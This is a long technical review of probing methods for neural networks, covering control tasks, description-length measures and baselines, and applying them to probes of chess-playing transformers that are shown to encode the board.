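Hewitt and Liang would probably accept the description of the look-up table, since they calculate the same ceiling themselves. The control is meant to be a pure memory task. Memorising may be a respectable way for people to learn English, but the purpose of probing is to find out what the network learned. If the probe has memorised that "dogs" is a noun, that reflects only the probe's training data.

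The two groups also disagree about what counts as a misleading probe. Hewitt and Liang found that hidden-layer probes often misclassified singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plurals. They suggest that an expressive probe can combine separate clues, here a plural ending and a proper noun, into a category that the network doesn't represent. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. That answer is convincing if the aim is to measure all the available information, but less so if the aim is to describe how the network encodes it.

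Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question on Pimentel and colleagues' own terms. They write a probe's cross-entropy loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true distribution of labels given the activations, q is the probe's prediction, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q is from p. The loss can be low because the representation contains a lot of information about the labels or because the probe fits p closely, and the equation has a separate term for each.

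They then show that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same weakness. If researchers measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, both methods estimate the mutual information with an error of

KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c)

apart from a constant, where the subscript c marks the control. The error is small if the probe fits the real and control data about equally well, but nobody can compute either term. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the activations identify the word and the word determines the label. This doesn't affect comparisons between probes on the same activations, where the missing term is the same for every probe, but it could affect comparisons between networks.

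Zhu and Rudzicz also report that the two criteria "highly agree" in practice, across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages. The rank correlations between them are only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as high because measuring the same criterion by accuracy and by loss gives correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. The correlations could equally be low because all of these criteria are noisy guides to choosing a probe.

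### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov offer one way to make ease of extraction precise. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send that label, so a good probe shortens the message. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too. The total is the description length, which is low only if the labels follow from the activations by a rule that is simple or quick to learn.

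In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block has t₁ labels, and she sends it without a probe at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

The sum runs over the blocks, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i of them.

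Suppose there are 4 classes and 32 labels, sent in blocks of 8, 8 and 16. The first block takes 16 bits. On the real task, the probe gives the correct labels a probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, so those blocks take 8 and 2.4 bits, for a total of 26.4. On a control task, the probe learns more slowly and gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, so those blocks take 16 bits each, for a total of 48. If the control probe reaches 0.9 after training on all 32 labels, its final accuracy may equal that of the real probe, but its total is still 48 bits because the labels have already been sent.

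The variational version charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights before training, and β is the distribution after training. The total code length is the number of bits needed to send the probe plus the expected number needed to send the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits to send, and the method removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need.

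Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online description length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

A probe on the word embeddings predicts random labels more accurately than real ones, because only the real labels depend on context. Description length ranks the two tasks as expected, and is almost twice as long for the random labels. Of the ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight gave the wrong order when the tasks were compared by accuracy, and none did when they were compared by description length.

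The variational version also helps show whether a probe large enough to memorise the real labels actually does so, which selectivity does not settle. On ELMo's first layer, the hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control. The real task needed a much smaller probe than the control, and most of the full-size probe's capacity was not necessary for its score on the real tags.

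Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When probes labelled phrases by type from ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 86.4% with trained weights and 77.6% with random ones, while the online description length was 570 kilobits for the trained weights and 1,081 for the random ones. Description length takes more work to measure than accuracy, but the online version only requires training an ordinary probe several times on growing parts of the data. Barez and colleagues recommend it for judging the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity.

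### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe itself can learn, which suggests that control accuracy is a property of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* tested this by running the same control task on trained and untrained copies of GPT-2.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real / control | Untrained GPT-2, real / control |
|---|---|---|
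| Linear | 89.6 / 48.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |
| With hidden layers | 94.0 / 69.6 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 13.1 / 7.7 |

The linear probe's control accuracy was 13 points lower on the untrained network than on the trained one, and the accuracy of the probe with hidden layers was 24 points lower. The control labels were random in both cases, but the probe still had to recognise each word from its vector, and the trained network made this easier. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite in their experiment, where a linear probe scored 75.7% on the control with the untrained layer and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. This is probably because they kept the trained word embeddings, so the words were still easy to identify.

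The last row of the table shows the method that Li, Cotterell and Sachan propose. They add the question to GPT-2's input, along with a short sequence of trained vectors, and read the answer from the network's own output, without a separate classifier. This method has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, but it is the best by the random-network baseline, because on the untrained network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trust the second result, but the fact that the method works well only with a trained network doesn't show that its trained vectors memorise little.

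Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Between layers or networks, it can rise because the real label is easier to read or because words are harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe is 5.4 points more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, although its accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags is 0.6 points lower. Voita and Titov's description lengths for the real tags are shorter on the first layer, and those for the control labels are much longer on the second. The second layer's higher selectivity seems to come more from words being harder to recognise than from parts of speech being better encoded.

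### Matching the control to the shortcut

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for anything larger. A control task needs a feature that recurs between training and test data, as words do, and that a probe could use to guess the label without reading the property of interest. Whole sentences rarely recur, and neither do most chess positions.

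Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built the controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* around such a feature. They studied two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. At each step of the reasoning, they copied the model's activations into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 sets of questions.

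Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could take a shortcut by estimating how far along the reasoning is and predicting the usual success rate at that point. One control from Mehrafarin and Konstas measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions. It gives all activations at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. Their other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This keeps the true success rate at each position but breaks the link between the label and the particular question, so a probe can do better than chance only by using the shortcut.

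Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The shuffled control shows that position alone predicts the real label only slightly better than chance, so the shortcut explains little of the probes' average performance. The control with one random label per position scores higher because all activations at a position share a label, which gives the probe a stronger pattern to learn than the mixed real labels do. The average is misleading for one set of questions, about causal judgement, where the probe for Qwen scored 0.524 on the real labels, 0.021 below the control with random position labels and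 only 0.042 above the shuffled one.

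## How should controls be built for a chess probe?

A control task for chess needs a key, the feature that determines which random label an example gets. Hewitt and Liang used the word itself as the key. In chess, neither the whole position nor the piece on a square works, though these are the most natural candidates.

### Why shuffled positions and renamed pieces fail

If every position gets a random label, Hewitt and Liang's ceiling for a control task is close to chance on new games, because whole positions rarely recur after the opening. With yes-or-no labels and 5% of test positions repeated from training, a probe that memorised every training label would score only 52.5%, compared with 50% for a probe that memorised nothing.

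*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of language models on a board game, nevertheless treats a result like this as evidence about probe capacity. Its linear probes predict properties of the board and are scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With permuted labels, the AUC on held-out data averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61. The paper argues that a probe able to reach a high score by fitting noise would have done so here. But a probe of unlimited capacity would also average 0.50, for the same reason as in Liétard and colleagues' shuffled control. Testing whether a probe can fit noise requires measuring its accuracy on the training examples.

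Shuffled labels are still useful for finding leaks. If a probe reliably scores above chance on them, it has received information about the test labels, for example because someone selected features on the whole dataset before splitting it. The spread of scores also shows how high a probe can score by luck, which was 0.61 in that study. To check that no game falls on both sides of the split, a researcher can give each game one random label. Neighbouring positions then share a label and have similar activations, so a probe will beat chance if the split has put them on different sides.

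McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used a random control to rule out "separability of arbitrary points". They replaced each concept with a number drawn separately for every position. Because they had removed duplicate positions, no probe could have predicted these numbers on the test set. They split their data by position rather than by game, but most games supplied only one or two of the roughly 160,000 positions, which came from 100,000 games.

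Using the piece as the key fails in the opposite way. Suppose the control renames the 13 possible contents of a square at random, so that every white knight becomes a "black rook" and every empty square a "white pawn". A linear probe can solve the renamed task exactly as well as the real one by reordering the rows of its matrix, so selectivity is zero whether the activations encode the board perfectly or not at all. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because a word is distinct from its part of speech, whereas in a board-state probe the piece is already the label.

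### Keys that recur

A usable key has to recur across games and be decodable from the activations with the probe. It should also carry information that could help the probe on the real task. The last move and the move number meet all three conditions. For example, after a move to f3, that square is certainly occupied, and on the third turn most pieces are still on their starting squares.

For a board-state probe, the researcher can draw a complete random board for each square on which the last move might have ended. Part of such a table might look like this:

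| Last move ended on | Control label for e4 | Control label for f3 | Control label for d8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | empty | white knight | black queen |
| f3 | white pawn | empty | empty |
| d5 | empty | empty | black rook |

Every position in which the last move ended on f3 gets the labels in the f3 row. If the labels follow the real proportions for each square, as in the part-of-speech control, a probe can score well by predicting "empty" everywhere, so the control accuracy needs its own baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

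This control is easy to memorise because it has only 64 keys. Using the whole move as the key makes it harder to memorise, since there are 1,792 pairs of squares that some piece could move between on an empty board. The researcher can also draw one random board for each move number, which tests whether the probe can tell how far the game has gone.

Random boards measure how well a probe could exploit a key, such as the move number, but not how much the key reveals about the real board. To measure that, the researcher can shuffle the real boards among positions with the same move number. A table of the most common contents of each square at each move number provides a similar check without a probe. Counting pieces on their starting squares can by itself affect a score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a chess study in which a method for splitting activations into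 features scored 0.52 on board reconstruction at layer 1 when these pieces counted. Probes find little information about the board at that layer.

The choice of token affects how easily a probe can recognise the key. Balogh and Jelasity record activations at the token that completes a move, usually its destination square, so the key is the network's input at that point. Karvonen records White's turns at the full stop after a move number. That character is always the same, so the network has to bring in information about the last move from earlier tokens. The control would probably be easier for a probe in the first case, even if the two probes had equal capacity. Li and colleagues found this problem with GPT-2, where the same control was harder on an untrained network.

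No published chess probing study appears to have used a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, where inputs that share a recurring feature always get the same random label. McGrath and colleagues drew a new random target for each position. Karvonen compared his probes with probes on random networks, as did Jenner and colleagues. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports no random-label control.

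The closest board-game example comes from Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) cite Hewitt and Liang's procedure but change the boards instead of the labels. They move the contents of every cell to another cell according to one fixed random map, run the network on the scrambled boards and train probes to predict the original concept.

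The scrambled-board control shows how much the network's processing depends on the normal arrangement of the board, not how much the probe memorises random labels. On the raw input, the scramble only changes the order of the numbers, so a linear probe does equally well on normal and scrambled boards, and selectivity is zero by construction. In chess, a scramble would also put pawns on the back row and kings next to each other, and a network might process such boards badly simply because they are strange.

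### How many random labels can a linear probe fit?

Even without a recurring key, a probe can fit random labels if it has enough weights for the number of training examples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how often this is possible for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose that the classifier has w weights, including the constant, and that the N examples are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. The share of all possible labellings that it can fit perfectly is

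share = 2^(1−N) × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to w−1

If activations have only two numbers, each example is a point on a plane and the classifier is a straight line, defined by three weights. According to the formula, a line can fit 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the exclusive-or patterns, where opposite corners share a label. With six points, a line can fit 32 of the 64 labellings, or half.

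The share of labellings a probe can fit is one half when N = 2w. A probe on 512 activations plus a constant has 513 weights, so it can fit half of all labellings of 1,026 examples. (Karvonen's probes have no constant, which lowers the figure to 1,024.) The share falls sharply around this point because it equals the probability of at most w−1 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. The 513-weight probe can fit every labelling of 513 examples and about 99% of labellings of 950, but only about 1% of labellings of 1,100.

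| Probing data | Weights per yes-or-no probe | Half of labellings fit at | Examples available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 10,000 games | 513 | 1,026 | about 300,000 |
| McGrath and colleagues, rarest concept | 16,385 | 32,770 | 50,363 |
| *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment*, standard chess | 1,025 | 2,050 | at most 1,500 |
| *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment*, Chess960 | 1,025 | 2,050 | 240 |

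Karvonen used about 300,000 positions, nearly 300 times the halfway point. Positions from the same game are similar, so they count for less than the same number of independent examples. But even one position per game would give 10,000 examples, almost ten times the halfway point. A probe that detects, for example, whether there is a white knight on f3 therefore can't reach high accuracy by memorizing the answer for each position.

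*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment* uses two datasets, a larger one from a standard test suite and a smaller one of 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that randomises the starting arrangement of the back row. Both are small enough that a linear probe on 1,024 activations, with no penalty on its weights, could fit virtually any labelling of either, so a perfect fit to the training data would mean nothing. Accuracy on held-out positions is still evidence, but it depends heavily on the penalty and on which positions are in the training set.

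Dataset size could also explain one of the paper's results. Several concepts were harder to predict in Chess960 when the probes trained only on Chess960 than when they trained only on standard chess. The paper suggests that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But with five-fold cross-validation, the Chess960 probes trained on only 192 positions. Training the standard-chess probes on 192 positions too would help separate the two explanations.

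Cover's limit applies when every example has its own random label, so a dataset above the limit does not rule out memorising by key. There are only 64 destination squares, well below 513, however many games the researcher collects. A large dataset and a control task therefore exclude different kinds of memorisation.

### Labels that the probe can compute

For most chess probes, memorisation is a smaller threat than the probe computing the label itself. The probe can do this when the label is a simple function of the network's input and the activations still contain that input in a simple form.

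Material balance is the clearest case. Players conventionally count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9:

material = (P + 3N + 3B + 5R + 9Q) − (P′ + 3N′ + 3B′ + 5R′ + 9Q′)

Unprimed letters count one player's pieces, and primed letters count the opponent's. In a network such as AlphaZero or Leela, each count is a sum of the ones and zeros in the input grids. A linear probe on the raw input can therefore compute material exactly, so a probe on the activations could score perfectly even if the network did nothing to compute material.

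A piece is pinned to its king if moving it would expose the king to attack. For example, suppose it is White's move, with a white king on e1 and a black rook on e8. There may also be a white knight on e3 and a white bishop on e5.

| | No bishop on e5 | Bishop on e5 |
|---|---|---|
| No knight on e3 | no pin (the king is in check) | bishop pinned |
| Knight on e3 | knight pinned | no pin (each piece shields the king if the other moves) |

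This is the exclusive-or pattern again, which a linear score on the raw input can't reproduce. A probe that gets all four right must be using something the network has computed from the input.

A small change in a label's definition can move it from one group to the other. The difference between the two sides' queen counts is a weighted sum, but whether only one side has a queen is an exclusive-or. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) includes the second label among its concepts.

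### The input baseline

An argument like the one about pins shows that a linear probe on the raw input can't be perfect, but it doesn't show how well the probe will do on real games. Pins are more common when the enemy has bishops on certain squares and when the king has not castled, and a linear probe can use these clues. The researcher therefore has to measure the input baseline by training the same probe on the raw input with the same examples and labels.

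A penalty on the probe's weights can keep it from computing material from the raw board. McGrath and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. Computing material takes a weight for nearly every type of piece on every square, and in units of pawns the absolute values of these weights add up to about 2,660. At the weakest penalty strength they tried for numerical concepts, 0.003, the penalty would be about 8. If material differences had a standard deviation of two pawns, always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of only 4, so the penalised probe would have a lower total loss if it ignored most of the board.

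This fits their finding that probes could predict the simple material difference only after the network had trained, even though the calculation is linear. They infer that the trained network holds material in a compact form. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns compactness. An input baseline without the penalty would show that the information was linearly available from the start, so it is worth running the baseline both with and without the penalty.

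An input baseline gives the probe fewer numbers than a layer of the network does. AlphaZero's input in this study has 7,616 numbers, covering the current position and the seven before it, while each layer has 16,384 activations. A random-network baseline is also needed because it gives the probe as many activations as the trained network does.

Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that an untrained network was not a helpful baseline for Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses a small neural network. They tested whether probe accuracy predicted a concept's importance, which they measured by how much strength networks lost when trained without examples of the concept. Across six concepts, the correlation was 0.69 for the linear probe's accuracy and 0.64 after subtracting its accuracy on an untrained network. This is a reason not to use the baseline to judge importance, but the baseline is still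 suitable for testing whether training made a concept easier to decode.

When a chess network takes a list of moves as input, the researcher has to decide what counts as simple input for the control. It could be, for example, the move number alone, the last move, how often each move has occurred in the game, or the full list with a separate set of inputs for every turn. When no single choice is obviously right, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends testing a series of such baselines, each containing the one before.

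Garg also proposes a way to express the result. The floor is the best score possible from the simple inputs, the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom. The probe's score then becomes

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The accuracy ceiling is 100% for labels that a program computes from the position. If a pin probe is 90% accurate and its input baseline is 70% accurate, the probe has recovered 20 of the 30 available points, or 67%. A probe with 97% accuracy and a 95% baseline has recovered only 40%. The ceiling is lower for a label such as a player's rating, which the moves do not fully determine.

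The floor and ceiling can change with the data. In one of Garg's experiments outside chess, a probe's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, but the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. In chess, the floor is more likely to change. Boards are easy to guess in the opening, so a comparison between openings and endgames needs a separate floor for each.

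A network may also discard some of its raw input while computing something new, so a probe on its activations could score below a baseline probe on the input. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, handles this by giving the probe both the input and the activations and measuring how much it improves on a probe given only the input.

Another approach is to choose examples on which the simple calculation fails. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied networks that track nested brackets. The depth of nesting is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which is as easy to compute as material, so a follow-up experiment probed for which brackets were open, at points where the count did not help. Lovering and colleagues made their negative examples in Hex by moving the pieces of a pattern to random cells, so that counting pieces could not reveal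 the pattern. For pins, a researcher could pair each pinned position with one in which an extra piece blocks the line, and balance the pairs so that the extra piece does not reveal the answer.

### The first-move baseline

Future-move probes need a stronger baseline than the raw board. In the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, someone who sees the board and knows that White will first move a knight to g6 could probably guess the third move, rook to h4. Leela's final activations must contain its choice of first move, because the policy head computes it from them. A probe could combine that move with the positions of the pieces and infer the third move from patterns in its own training puzzles.

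The first-move baseline is a probe that receives the board and the true first move, but none of the network's activations. It measures how well later moves can be predicted from those inputs alone. For example, if a player captures a piece and the opponent recaptures, the third move often captures on the same square again, so repeating the first move's target square sometimes predicts the third move's target correctly.

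A linear baseline that receives the board and the first move as separate inputs can only add their effects, so it can't learn that a rook move matters only after a knight reaches g6. Giving it the board after the first move helps, as does using a bilinear form or a small hidden layer. A full chess engine would be too strong a baseline, because it would find every third move from the board alone and no probe could beat it. The baseline should have about the same capacity and training data as the probe on the activations.

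Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, faced a similar problem with language models that complete rhyming couplets. Probes at the end of the first line could predict the word that would end the second, but Ma and Rui caution that the activations may simply carry forward the first line's rhyme word, without any planning. They also compared probes on ordinary text with guesses based on word frequency, and the probes were not clearly better at predicting eight tokens ahead. The equivalent control for a chess probe is to guess the most common target squares among third moves.

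A probe might also take a shortcut by relying on similar puzzles in its training set. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested an image-generating network on chess puzzles and compared it with copying the move from the most similar training position. Copying found the best next move in 18.6% of puzzles, against 5.5% for a random legal move. When at least 13 squares differed from the nearest training position, copying succeeded only 8.7% of the time. The same copying method would work as a baseline for the third move, and scoring a probe separately on puzzles unlike those in its training set would show how much it relies on similar ones.

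### A protocol

The protocol starts with the data split, because a leak there would affect every later score. All probes should use the same split and training procedure, and the researcher should choose the layer and the penalty without looking at the test set. The first-move and nearest-puzzle baselines apply only to future-move probes.

| Control | Result to look for | What that result excludes |
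|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate positions and keep each game on one side of the split | The real score stays high | Recall of particular games or positions |
| Shuffle the labels, then try one random label per game | Chance accuracy on the test set | Leaks between training and test data |
| Guess the most common label for each move number | The real score is clearly higher | Guessing from typical boards |
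| Fix random labels by last move, then by move number | Control accuracy is close to guessing the most common label | A look-up table based on that key |
| Train the same probe on the raw input, with and without the penalty | The score on activations is clearly higher | The probe computing the label from the input by itself |
| Train the same probe on a random network | The score on the trained network is clearly higher | An effect of the architecture alone |
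| Give a probe the board and the true first move | The score on activations is clearly higher | Inferring the later move from the first, at that probe's capacity |
| Copy the later move from the nearest training puzzle | The score on activations is clearly higher, including on unfamiliar puzzles | Recall of similar puzzles |

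## Do networks that read only move lists encode the board?

Small transformers that learn only from lists of chess moves encode the board, and a linear probe can read nearly all of it from their activations. The most detailed evidence comes from Karvonen's two networks. Other researchers have since decoded the board from networks that read a different notation. It is less clear how these networks compute the board, or whether general-purpose language models also encode it.

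An earlier test relied on a network's predictions alone. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal and colleagues gave a move-list network a game that stopped halfway through a move, such as "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", and checked which square it predicted for the bishop on f1. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network had not tracked which piece was on f1, because bishops can't move sideways. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it had not tracked White's pawn there. This tests one piece at a time, while a set of probes covers all 64 squares at once.

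### Trained and untrained networks

Karvonen's 25-million-parameter network scored 46% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300, and his 50-million-parameter network scored 64%. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each network and for an untrained copy of each.

| Network | Squares | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
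| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Training the 8-layer network removes 96% of the probe's errors on squares, and training the 16-layer network removes 98%. The extra layers also reduce the average number of wrong squares per board from 0.58 to 0.26.

Linear probes read the board most accurately three quarters of the way through each network, at layer 6 in one and layer 12 in the other. Karvonen remarks that computing the board as early as possible would seem more efficient, since it would leave more layers for choosing a move. This would help only if the network needed those extra layers, because training rewards only the final prediction.

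### How much of the 75% is guesswork?

Probes on the untrained networks still get three quarters of the squares right. Karvonen doesn't report how well a constant guess would do, but figures from Balogh and Jelasity allow a rough estimate for games from the same website. They give each probe's accuracy on all squares and its "piece accuracy", which counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one. Every error falls on one of those squares, so

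1 − accuracy = share of those squares × (1 − piece accuracy)

For the network trained on Lichess games to predict the next token, this gives 0.0302 = share × 0.0818, so the share is about 37%. At least 63% of squares are therefore empty on average, and a probe that always answered "empty" would get about 63% right.

A fixed guess for each square would do better, because some squares usually hold the same piece. Suppose that both sides' f-, g- and h-pawns are on their starting squares 75% of the time, and those six squares are empty 20% of the time. Answering "pawn" instead of "empty" there would add 6 × 0.55 / 64, or about 5 percentage points, for a total of 68%.

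The probe can also estimate how far the game has gone, because a GPT-style network adds a vector to each token that depends on its place in the text, even when the weights are random. This helps the probe predict the board, since most pieces are still on their starting squares early in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues removed most of these advantages in their study of the 8-layer network by leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares, then measuring F1 on the remaining pieces. The linear probe scored 0.98 on the trained network and 0.26 on an untrained one. So most of the 75% comes from empty squares and pieces that haven't moved, and an untrained network provides little information about where the other pieces have gone.

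### Which pieces are hardest to find?

The next table gives Karvonen's F1 scores by piece type. Each cell gives the score for the player to move, then the score for the opponent.

| Contents | 8 layers, trained | 16 layers, trained | 16 layers, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.998 / 0.985 | 0.997 / 0.983 | 0.644 / 0.667 |
| Queen | 0.992 / 0.986 | 0.998 / 0.986 | 0.570 / 0.576 |
| Rook | 0.986 / 0.973 | 0.995 / 0.987 | 0.646 / 0.647 |
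| Bishop | 0.994 / 0.985 | 0.998 / 0.996 | 0.475 / 0.480 |
| Knight | 0.991 / 0.986 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.499 / 0.473 |
| Pawn | 0.997 / 0.980 | 0.994 / 0.997 | 0.631 / 0.602 |
| Empty | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.818 |

On the untrained network, the probe scores lowest on bishops and knights and highest on kings and rooks. Training nearly eliminates these differences. In the 16-layer network, bishops go from the lowest scores to among the highest, which is hard to explain if the probe is only guessing from typical positions.

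The trained networks also encode the mover's pieces more accurately than the opponent's. This holds for all six types of piece in the 8-layer network and for every type except pawns in the 16-layer one. The untrained network shows no consistent difference. A likely reason is that the network is about to predict a move by one of the mover's pieces, so an error about where that piece stands harms the prediction more. The gap is largest for kings in the 16-layer network. Every board has exactly one opposing king, so if precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.983 means the probe misplaces it on about 1 board in 60.

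### Facts that involve several pieces

Karvonen and colleagues also trained linear probes for properties that depend on more than one square, using activations from layer 6 of the 8-layer network. Here are the F1 scores for some of them.

| Property, for the player to move | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
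| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Squares a piece can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Has a fork (one piece attacking several) | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A pin is on the board | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Can capture the opposing queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Some of the high scores require little knowledge of the board. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a probe can detect check if the network retains that sign for a few characters. Castling also has its own symbol in the text, and the right to castle becomes less common as the game goes on. This explains why a probe on an untrained network reaches 0.89.

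The scores for forks and pins are harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent these properties linearly, and say more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. An untrained network is a weak baseline here, because a probe with no useful information about a rare property will always predict "no" and get an F1 of zero. An input baseline on the true board would show how much of the pin probe's 0.67 could come from clues such as an uncastled king.

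### Player skill

The skill probes test whether the network encodes player skill, which isn't part of the board state. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. But most games in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and always guessing 1725 would be wrong by at most 175 points for anyone in that range. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of distinguishing players below 1550 from players above 2050, on which the probes reached 88.6% and 90.5% accuracy.

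If the two groups are the same size, guessing would give 50%, so the untrained networks' scores of about 70% mean that the probes are getting some information about skill from the text. For example, weaker and stronger players may choose different openings or exchange pieces at different rates. An input baseline that predicts skill from counts of the characters or moves in each game would measure how well such clues predict skill.

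In the untrained networks, skill probes become more accurate at deeper layers, which Karvonen calls "peculiar" and does not explain. This may be because each random layer mixes in more of the earlier text in a non-linear way, which gives the probe more kinds of patterns to use. Untrained layers also improved probe accuracy in Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits.

In the trained networks, skill is easiest to read at the final layer, whereas board accuracy peaks earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill while it computes the board and possible moves, then uses the estimate near the final layer to choose among those moves. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves as low-skill. This fits the idea that the probe detects bad moves, although those games also differ from normal ones in other ways.

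### Finding the board without labels

A probe finds only what its labels ask for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break activations into simpler parts without any labels. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is active. A penalty during training keeps most of these values at zero. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of these autoencoders on the chess network, using 4,096 or 8,192 features for vectors of 512 numbers.

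They then tested whether the features corresponded to facts about the board. Using 1,000 games, they looked for features that indicated a certain piece on a certain square with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever one of the features for that piece and square was active. They call the F1 score of the resulting board "board reconstruction". A second score, "coverage", is the average F1 score of the best-matching single feature for each combination of piece and square.

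| Method | Board reconstruction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Best autoencoder, untrained network | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(An appendix to the paper gives only 0.67 and 0.41 for the best autoencoder on the trained network, without explaining the difference.)

Reconstruction is higher than coverage because many features detect a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose that the knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions and that each of five features detects it in a different 200 of them, with no false alarms. Each feature has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, even though the five features together detect the knight in all 1,000 positions.

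The autoencoder is trained without the true board, so its score of 0.85 is good evidence that the board is a prominent part of the activations and not a faint pattern that only a supervised probe can find. The researchers did use the true board to decide what each feature meant, but the same procedure scored 0.01 on the untrained network. The linear probe's higher score of 0.98 shows that the activations contain more information about the board than the autoencoder's features recover.

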